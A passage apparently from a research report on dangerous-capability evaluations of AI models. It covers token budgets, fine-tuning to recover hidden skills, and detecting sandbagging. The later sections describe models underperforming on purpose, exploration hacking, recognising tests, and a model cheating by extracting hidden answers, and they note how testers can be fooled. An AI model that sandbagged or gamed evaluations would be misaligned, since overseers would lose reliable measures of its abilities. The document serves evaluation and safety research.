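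A laboratory protocol, by contrast, can be fully tested only by carrying it out, which takes weeks, materials and skill, and a failure may not show whether the protocol or the person was at fault. A novice therefore gains little from having a hundred protocols. An expert could throw out the obviously bad ones, and a state laboratory could try several dozen, so the value of extra attempts rises with the actor's skill and resources.

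Pass@k can overstate how much a model helps in practice, as results on medical questions show. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on HealthBench, a set of difficult medical conversations that a grader marks against doctors' criteria. When they split the same token budget into ten separate runs, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%, but a patient would not know which of the ten answers to trust. In a small pilot, they found that using a language model to choose among the answers could recover much of the performance lost to this selection problem on some benchmarks, so an attacker without expertise may still have some ability to pick out good answers.

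For an inability claim, pass@k is a safer measure than best-of-n. If a model's pass@100 is below the threshold, no selector choosing among the same hundred answers can raise the score above it. If pass@k is above the threshold and a developer wants to argue that an attacker couldn't find the right answer, the developer should measure best-of-n with the best selector the attacker could plausibly have.

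### What larger budgets have revealed

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, asked how much an attacker could gain from a very small budget. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, on 36 hacking challenges from a competition for high school students. With up to 20 rounds of interaction, it succeeded in 58% of single attempts. They then allowed eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36, and compared five ways to use it:

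- repeated attempts
- more rounds in each attempt
- rewriting the prompt after each failure
- training the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

The best result was a success rate above 80%, more than 40% higher than the baseline in relative terms. Part of this gain comes from counting a success in any of several attempts, which wouldn't help against a target that allows only one. The most effective method was to have the model read its last failed attempt and revise its instructions. This beat plain repetition, so even a carefully measured pass@k can underestimate an attacker who learns from failures. Both the model and the challenges could quickly become outdated, so the study is better evidence about the methods than about any current model's level.

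In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with much larger budgets, which AISI and Irregular had each run on part of their private task sets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Older models had mostly stopped improving early, and METR's GPT-4 agents had done so by 500,000 tokens. Models released from November 2025 onwards could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

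The clearest case of a budget hiding a capability is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes ten attempts by that Anthropic model, with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

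AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt would have recorded no completed attacks by any of these models, and could have made a hundred attempts with the same result.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software engineering tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most dangerous.

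A larger token budget also raises AISI's headline estimate, which is the length of hacking task, in human time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. For the best models in its study, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set was 12 hours when AISI described it earlier in the year. AISI kept the 2.5 million limit for its long-running trend so that it could compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

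Extra budget helps on some tasks but adds little on others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack and defence by cost. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success climbed steadily as the spending limit rose. When the agents investigated attacks by searching security logs, the strongest models came close to their best performance within about 20 tool calls.

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They ran each task five times under each of two conditions. The scaffold told the model whether each answer was right in one condition but not in the other. The first column of results below gives the gain from raising the usual published token budget to a much larger one, and the second gives the gain from splitting the larger budget into ten shorter runs.

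| Benchmark | Usual and larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
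| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

These are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. Newer models generally gained less from being restarted. On FrontierMath, the three newest did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one, because each short run ended before the model had got far enough.

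### The Erdős problems

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published an unusually open record of what models can achieve with larger budgets. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved when they chose them. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures and the other models solved none. These results don't directly measure dangerous abilities, but a computer program checks every proof, much as running an exploit shows whether it works.

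Because of a billing error, the main run also tested the effect of a larger budget. Astra's real prices were about twice the prices the software used, so the attempts that ran out of money had spent between $545 and $572. With the extra money, Astra solved a third problem at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count that problem in the score.

They then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and across all attempts it solved five.

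| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. Because the set-ups varied, the extra solutions can't be credited to spending alone.

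The success rates are as uneven as in the example of one task in ten. Astra solved two problems on every attempt but failed all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. That is only about three attempts per problem, and Astra would fail three in a row one time in eight even on a problem it could solve half the time. The record therefore doesn't show that any particular one of the 56 was beyond it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

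### What a plateau shows

Testers can plot the score against the budget and check whether the curve is still rising where the test stopped. If it is, the score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more of the same kind of effort in the same scaffold had stopped helping. METR has asked developers to publish such plots.

The choice of axis can make rising scores look like a plateau. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. On a linear axis, the curve seems to flatten, because the step from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds only about as many points as the step from 1 million to 2 million. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same width, the same results form a roughly straight, rising line.

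McFadyen and colleagues use a numerical test. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it into points per tenfold increase:

slope at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2.

They call growth weak if this is below 1 point. On AISI's set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still above that mark at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, two of five models had levelled off by 100 million tokens, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached its limit at a low score, while the newer version of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

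Even a real plateau may come from the scaffold. The agent may have hit a limit on turns or time, or lost its early findings when the conversation grew too long. Wei and colleagues saw agents send the same command repeatedly, which uses up any budget without progress. On HealthBench, longer runs did not improve the score, but ten separate runs raised the pass rate by 28 points.

Feedback also affects how much repeated attempts help. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers within a run added 25 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether it was right, and 9 points when it didn't. A hacker's model gets this feedback from the target, so testers who withhold it may see a plateau that the attacker wouldn't.

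Testers should check how the failed runs ended to find out whether a plateau is an artefact. On TerminalBench, 39% of the failed runs with feedback used up all their tokens, which suggests that more tokens could help. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all ended because the model kept giving the same answer, so a larger budget would probably help little, but a fresh start or a different scaffold might help more. If the plateau stays at the same height under a second scaffold and with separate attempts, it is much better evidence of a limit in the model.

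### Choosing a budget when the attacker can spend more

Testers can often match a novice's whole budget. An average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, so the $1,000 that Goemans and colleagues allow a technical non-expert would buy about 100 runs. Running that many on each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks would cost roughly $71,000, which a large developer can easily afford. The five attempts per task in AISI's tests fall short of the novice's budget. Newer models and longer tasks can cost far more per run. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 per attempt on AISI's later network, so the same novice could pay for only about six attempts.

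No tester will match a state that can spend $10 million or more on one operation, so testers have to extrapolate the model's score to the attacker's budget and check whether it stays under the threshold. Suppose a model scores 19% with 25 million tokens and 22% with 50 million. The score rises about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so an attacker who spends 100 times as much as the 50-million-token run might reach 42%. A threshold of 50% would leave only 8 points to cover everything else the testers could have missed.

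Nobody knows how far such a line will hold, and AISI is still working on ways to forecast expensive runs from cheap ones. Testers can check the forecast by running a few of the most relevant tasks with 10 or 20 times the normal budget. On another Epoch AI benchmark, where models rebuild existing software, one model used up to a billion tokens, so very large runs are practical. Falling prices are another reason to test with larger budgets than attackers can afford today.

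Irregular proposes a different guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point. That is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is a poor stopping rule for an inability claim. The cost per success is undefined when no attempt succeeds, and an attacker who needs only one success may pay far more than the minimum.

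AISI's other idea, a "minimum informative budget", suits the purpose better. Testers raise the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. Wei and colleagues likewise want evaluators to increase the number and length of attempts until the gains stop, and to show that they have stopped. Most published results don't let readers check even what budget was used. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed for the benchmarks they used, 42 gave no token budget.

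## Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task

A model with good tools and a large budget can still fail because it has had no practice at the task, or because earlier training left it with a habit that lowers its score. The argument's fourth premise is that the testers trained the model on the task if the relevant actor could do the same.

Testers can fine-tune the model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect worked examples of the task done well, called demonstrations, and adjust the model's weights until it tends to produce the same text. For the invented web server task, a demonstration would be a transcript of an expert attacking a similar server, from the first ordinary username to the secret string. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely.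 This method needs no demonstrations, as long as the testers can recognise the secret string when the model returns it.

Both methods can reveal abilities that prompting misses, because a tester who relies on prompts has to guess what is holding the model back. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Few testers would think to check for that, but training on good answers can correct the habit even if nobody has noticed it. Training doesn't show what a model could do with better tools, however, so testers still need the other premises.

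### Why training should remove underperformance

Prompting a helpful-only model leaves open the possibility that the model sandbags on a few important tests. For that case, Josh Clymer of Redwood Research sets out an argument for training on the dangerous task itself. The developer trains the model on one set of tasks and measures it on another, and then argues as follows:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it probably also underperforms on the training tasks.
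2. The training signal penalises underperformance, so the model gets a worse score in training whenever it holds back.
3. Training removes the behaviour that it penalises, and the improvement carries over to the test tasks.

The third step is plausible because sandbagging seems easy to unlearn. A sandbagging model has to reason something like "this is a test, so I should do badly". Training can improve the score just by removing that reasoning, and Clymer expects this to take few examples, as removing refusals does. However, each step can fail.

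The training tasks may be too unlike the test tasks. Clymer imagines a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into a training set of five and a test set of five. One of the test tasks is colluding with other models. If the model sandbags only on collusion, the training set will contain no task on which it sandbags. Random splitting would work with thousands of tasks, but developers rarely have that many. Some developers also make the two sets different on purpose, so that training doesn't simply teach the model the test answers.

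A less obvious difference between the sets is that the model continues somebody else's text during supervised training but its own text in the test. A model that recognises its own writing could imitate the demonstrations faithfully in training and go back to underperforming in the test. One remedy is to build demonstrations from the model's own text with human corrections at irregular points, so that the model can't predict who wrote the next word.

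The second step fails if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do in its own way, as with the imagined model that solves physics problems best by simulation. People can compensate for a while with more effort, such as spending a week demonstrating a task that an agent does in five minutes. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it has a similar weakness if the graders can't tell the model's best work from its mediocre work.

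Even with a good signal, training may not bring out the model's full capability. A handful of demonstrations may be too few. If the model underperforms on only a few of many training tasks, its average score barely drops, so training does little to correct the problem. Training may also fail to converge. Clymer's example is a future model that can learn from a month of its own experience. The standard ways to train such a system over long sequences are known to be unstable, so a developer might have no way to train the model to show this ability even if it has it. He accepts that some underperformance may remain, provided that the safety margin covers it.

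### Models with a skill that researchers hid

Testers normally can't check whether training recovered a model's full ability, because they don't know what that ability is. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this in 2024 by hiding a skill they had already measured. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, using the score with the password as the measure of how much there was to recover.

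On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. On a fourth task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, training on the reference explanations never raised the model's score to the level it reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is probably because the hidden skill came from reinforcement learning, which worked better on this task than supervised training on those explanations.

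Hofstätter and colleagues followed this up in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) with models that were harder to unlock. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they made "circuit-broken" ones, trained with a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of the locked task. They tried several methods, including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning was generally the most effective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on the circuit-broken models.

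Fine-tuning did less well in a later test of the same two kinds of model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four locked versions of Mistral, an open-weight model. The training results below are averages over five runs.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-tuned | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned |
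|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training only selected components (the team's own method) | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than a simple prompt on the password-locked models, and its results varied widely between runs. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues trained on only a few multiple-choice questions, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds in that format. The team was also proposing its own method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, a developer that fine-tuned the second model once and tried nothing else might have reported a score of 18%, when the model reaches 51% with five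 examples in its prompt. Because a score after fine-tuning isn't automatically an upper bound, testers should repeat the training, vary the method, and base the inability claim on the highest score from any method.

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, worked with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. One team trained two models to underperform and tried to make their hidden skills hard to find. A second team had to work out which models in a group of five were underperforming. Training each locked model on one correct demonstration of the relevant task recovered all of the hidden performance. The researchers trained on that example many times and kept the checkpoint that scored best.

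Training on other tasks was much less reliable. One of the locked models, Cedar, underperformed on a wide range of tests, and a demonstration from almost any of them improved its performance on the others. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. Training it on general reasoning raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking.

Greenblatt and colleagues had found a similar pattern. Training on one locked subject unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that the researchers had never locked didn't help much. These results fit the first step of Clymer's argument. Training undoes the hiding only if the model also hides its ability on the training tasks. A developer that trains on harmless stand-ins to avoid creating a more dangerous model may therefore learn little about a skill that the model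 hides selectively.

Training the models to stop refusing didn't work for Taylor and colleagues either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests went down. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had reported success with this method. Taylor and colleagues think this is because those studies trained on examples much closer to the tests. This result is a good reason not to treat a helpful-only model as a substitute for training on the task.

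One weakness of all these experiments is that researchers created the underperformance on purpose, and a model that hid a skill for its own reasons might be harder to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with very small models that were locked from the start of training instead of afterwards. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations, which was still a small number. Clymer adds that such experiments can only show recovery up to a level that researchers already know how to observe. Nobody could build a test around a skill that nobody could bring out.

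### When good demonstrations are not available

For the most worrying skills, there may be no one who can write good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often well short of their own hidden ability, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

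Reinforcement learning can make a model better than its demonstrator, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model gets a task right once in 10,000 attempts and the testers can run only 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that they will see no successes and training will have nothing to reinforce. In the 2024 experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that hardly ever reached a right answer.

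A model could also cause this failure deliberately, by never trying the actions that would earn a reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues trained models to do it and found that the models could resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, although supervised training on ordinary examples quickly recovered the ability. Clymer thinks the cruder forms are easy to deal with, because a person can suggest a promising strategy, tell the model to try it, and check that it did.

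Supervised training and reinforcement learning seem to work best together. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) studied models that had learned to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, where the supervisor was too weak to check the answers fully. A summary from MATS, the fellowship programme behind the work, reports that neither method was reliable alone. Reinforcement learning almost always led the models to exploit flaws in the grading, and supervised training fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Combining them could recover the hidden ability, but only if the model couldn't tell training from deployment. A model that could tell the difference was able to perform well in training and sandbag again afterwards.

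Training on demonstrations can also make a model perform worse. Taylor and colleagues warn that reasoning models often develop their own style of working through a problem, and that training on another model's transcripts could disrupt it. If a model's score drops after supervised training, the training has probably damaged the model, and the testers should use the higher score from before.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

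In the experiment with Oak, the password raised the model's score on the hacking challenges by 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by about 35, so at least 20 points of that gain can't have come from the skill the researchers had hidden. Models that weren't hiding anything sometimes improved too, in two cases by 10 points. At noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

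A sceptical developer could object that testing a model after training it on the dangerous task measures a different model from the one it plans to release, because the trained model has learned something new. Answering this objection requires a definition of what a model can already do. Greenblatt and colleagues propose that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French like a professional, but couldn't include a French dictionary. The definition is sensible, but it makes it very hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since there could always be a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried.

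The amount of training is a clue. If three examples turn a failing model into an expert, the examples can't have contained much expertise, so most of it must have been there already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. As the model goes through its training examples for the first time, they record how badly it predicted each correct answer before learning from it, measured in bits. They add these up and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

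excess description length = total bits during training − n × (average bits per new example after training),

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose a model needs 6, 3, 2 and 1 bits for four examples, and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new one. The excess is 12 − 4 = 8 bits. If another model needs 1,000 examples at an average of 5 bits each to reach the same final level, its excess is 4,000 bits. The first model had probably acquired most of the skill before the training, and the second had to learn it.

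A few bits of information can be enough because an example may only need to show the model which of its existing skills to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem". One demonstration shows it which kind of answer the user wants without teaching it any arithmetic.

According to Donoway and colleagues, the excess per example should fall steadily as the training set grows if training is revealing an ability, and may rise for a while if it is teaching one. They report that this held in arithmetic and reasoning experiments on models of up to 14 billion parameters. But the measurement depends on the training method and doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, and a model that is only learning the answer format can produce a misleading pattern early on. There also seems to be no sharp boundary between revealing an ability and teaching one. When the researchers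 taught a model a related skill beforehand, it needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target skill, so a model can be close to having an ability that it still lacks.

For many inability claims, the developer doesn't have to settle whether fine-tuning taught the model the skill or revealed it. An attacker who can do the same training ends up with the same model. In the earlier example of the criminal group that trained a published model to hack, the victims are no better off either way. This is why it made sense for OpenAI to fine-tune gpt-oss on dangerous tasks before publishing its weights.

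When fine-tuning enables a model to do a dangerous task, it matters whether an attacker could do the same training. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, while teaching it a new one takes more data and is a more predictable obstacle. A novice can probably find one demonstration, but not ten thousand expert transcripts. Developers should therefore report how many examples each gain took and where they came from, as well as the final score.

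The distinction between teaching a skill and revealing it matters much more when nobody outside the company can train the model. The version that customers use already has a skill that training revealed, but not one that the testers taught to their own copy. A clever prompt might bring out the revealed skill, or the model might use it without being asked. To check whether training taught the skill, testers can give an older, weaker model the same training. If the older model gains just as much, the demonstrations probably supplied most of the skill. If the testers still can't tell, it is safer to count the whole gain as the model's ability.

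### When a developer can leave it out

A developer can reasonably skip this training if outsiders can't train the model and there is good evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. Clymer says that prompting a helpful-only model is enough in that case. The first condition isn't met if the company sells a fine-tuning service, like the one METR used to train GPT-4, even if the model stays on the company's servers. The weights also have to be safe from theft for at least as long as the claim is meant to hold. The second condition has become harder to meet since early 2025, because developers have now caught models holding back on other tasks.

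A developer that skips fine-tuning loses its most direct way to uncover a skill that the model hides selectively. It also loses its best estimate of what someone who stole the weights could do with them, and it won't know whether a low-scoring model would need extensive training to gain the skill or only a few examples.

Cost is a weak reason to skip fine-tuning when the task is short, since one demonstration was often enough in the experiments. It is a stronger reason when the task is as long as AISI's simulated network attack, where every expert transcript and every attempt by the model would be expensive. A developer could then train the model on shorter pieces of the attack, such as getting from one machine to the next, and keep a wider margin for the rest. A developer that does no fine-tuning should claim only that the model can't do the task with prompts and tools.

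## When the model itself may be underperforming

A model with good tools, a large budget and no habit of refusing can still score low because it holds back. The argument's fifth premise is that the model did not hold back. Balesni and colleagues describe a model whose real hacking ability is very dangerous but which underperforms in the test, so the developer classifies it as a medium risk.

Sandbagging is easy to confuse with other causes of a low score. In the invented web server task, four models might all fail to return the secret string:

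- One refuses, and writes that it won't attack the server.
- One makes little effort. It tries three usernames and hands in a report, and would probably be just as lazy on a harmless task of the same length.
- One sandbags. It finds the flaw, works out that success would count against it, and submits an exploit with a plausible mistake.
- One makes the same plausible mistake because its developer trained it to score low. It doesn't have to work anything out.

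Taylor and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could train a model this way to get past outside testers. An honest developer could also do it by accident, for instance with training that was supposed to remove dangerous knowledge but only hid it.

The score is too low in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Firmer instructions may get a lazy model to try harder, whereas a model that intends to fail can fail under any instructions. Testers may catch the third model by reading its reasoning, but not the fourth, which has no plan to write down.

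*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is harder to detect than most misbehaviour because testers have to compare the score with the model's real ability, which they may not know. The paper therefore tests the same model in two conditions. In one, the model answers data-analysis questions. In the other, a note also warns the model that it has already answered ten correctly and that models with more than ten correct answers will lose some of their abilities. A lower score with the note suggests sandbagging, but a model that holds back in both conditions would show no difference.

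### Whether the model could devise the strategy

Josh Clymer of Redwood Research lists three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't come up with the strategy, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and its successes and failures form a normal pattern.

The argument that a model can't come up with the strategy would be the most convincing if it were true. Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into a product of probabilities, and the same step works for sandbagging:

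P(model sandbags) = P(it can) × P(it does, if it can).

If the model can't sandbag, its motives don't matter. Clymer doubted that the models of early 2025 could reliably do the reasoning that sandbagging requires. He compared it to the reasoning of a prisoner whose warden says, "try to escape so I can see how clever you are", where most people would see why they shouldn't try very hard.

This argument no longer works for the strongest models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers tested models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then told them to score at a particular lower level. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at lowering their scores. Because the models were told to do this, the experiment doesn't show whether they would do it unprompted. However, GPT-6 Astra has since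 underperformed on AI safety research tasks.

A model that sandbags only in tests has to recognise when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously reasoned about being in an alignment evaluation, and that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed purely as a result of capabilities training. A model can therefore acquire this ability without developers teaching it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. The true rate may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

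A model can recognise a test without failing it on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between the two in open models, though it examined changes in behaviour in depth in just one model. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research no longer treats a correlation between GPT-5's awareness of being tested and its honesty as clear evidence that the model was honest because it had noticed the test.

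METR's experiment on GPT-5 is better evidence of cause and effect, because METR changed what the model could see. METR planted fake labels in some of its tasks, according to a passage from METR that the forum writer Ivanov quotes. GPT-5 refused more often when the labels indicated a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and it rarely mentioned the labels in its final output. Testers can count these open refusals. But a label that can make a model refuse could plausibly also make it try less hard, and nobody would see that in the transcript.

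Testers can use the same method as a check by running each task once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work. With access to the weights, they can also alter the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites research in which doing so reduced test-aware behaviour and made the outputs more like those in deployment. If scores rise when the model is less likely to recognise the test, the original scores were too low. If they stay the same, the check is reassuring only to the extent that the model failed to recognise the test.

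### Whether the scores follow the trend

If three generations of a model score 20%, 30% and 40% on a set of hacking tasks and the next scores 28%, testers should want to know why. Clymer thinks a sandbagging model might have trouble staying on a smooth curve, especially in the earliest cases. He also admits that many abilities don't develop smoothly, so a departure from the trend may mean little.

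Scores that fit the trend can also be misleading. A model that aims for 45% when it could reach 70% would look normal in this series. It could estimate a believable score from its predecessors' published results, and the MMLU experiment suggests that strong models can lower their scores to a requested level. The trend is no use if the earlier models deliberately underperformed too.

In 2026, testers also had trouble measuring the newest models precisely enough to compare them with a trend. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR (2026) obtained very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer.

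| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a reasonable estimate, but testers who replace a failed measurement with the trend can't also use the trend to check whether the model was sandbagging, because the estimate already assumes that the model is normal.

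### Whether the failures look normal

Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model that solves difficult hacking challenges but fails simple ones is worth investigating. Clymer argues that if a sandbagging model holds back on only a few tasks, the gap in its abilities is more noticeable, while if it holds back on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the habit.

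The dilemma applies to programming, where developers know roughly what performance to expect, but hardly to skills that nobody can predict. Clymer's example is a model manipulating its own internal activity to fool a detector. Nobody knows how good a given model should be at this, so a low score wouldn't look odd. Many of the skills that matter most for models acting on their own are unpredictable in the same way.

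*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a statistical test for deliberate failure from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to identify people who exaggerate their symptoms. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. Guessing produces a score of 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 tests, so a person who scores 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

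The test failed on small language models. When researchers told them to underperform, they favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B mostly followed a rule based on position. Testers could look for that pattern too, but a more sophisticated model could imitate a weaker model's accuracy and spread of answers. It also doesn't need to score below chance, since a score of 70% would keep it under an 80% threshold.

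### The 2025 auditing game

When Taylor and colleagues hid skills in two models, Cedar and Oak, they also tested how well people can detect hidden underperformance. The red team, which prepared the models, added three decoys that weren't hiding anything. A blue team of three or four people had to tell the decoys from Cedar and Oak without knowing how the red team had made any of the models. It could compare each one with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest.

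The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models. To win, it had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each decoy no more than 50%. Taylor and colleagues think this rule probably led the team to exaggerate its estimates.

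| Model | What it really was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Decoy that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Decoy that switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Decoy, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

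The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Before it could train the models, it concluded that Cedar was the only one fit for deployment.

Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to copy a real weaker model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it worked through the items sensibly and answered 8 instead of 11. The weaker model answered 6. Nothing about Cedar's answer looks deliberate. In an easier practice game, the red team had trained its sandbagging models on examples of a model following instructions to underperform. One of them made obviously intentional mistakes, and the blue team caught it.

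There were also false alarms. An automated reviewer found Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test suspicious because it was almost exactly half. Yew was a copy of the blue team's honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team found its behaviour suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better. Prompting didn't help much either, because some honest models improved more than Cedar, even with unrelated prompts such as Bible verses.

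The most useful method in the first phase was the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Deception probes gave Cedar raised scores in many tests. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. Niyigaba and colleagues cite later work in which probes varied from model to model and generalised poorly between types of deception.

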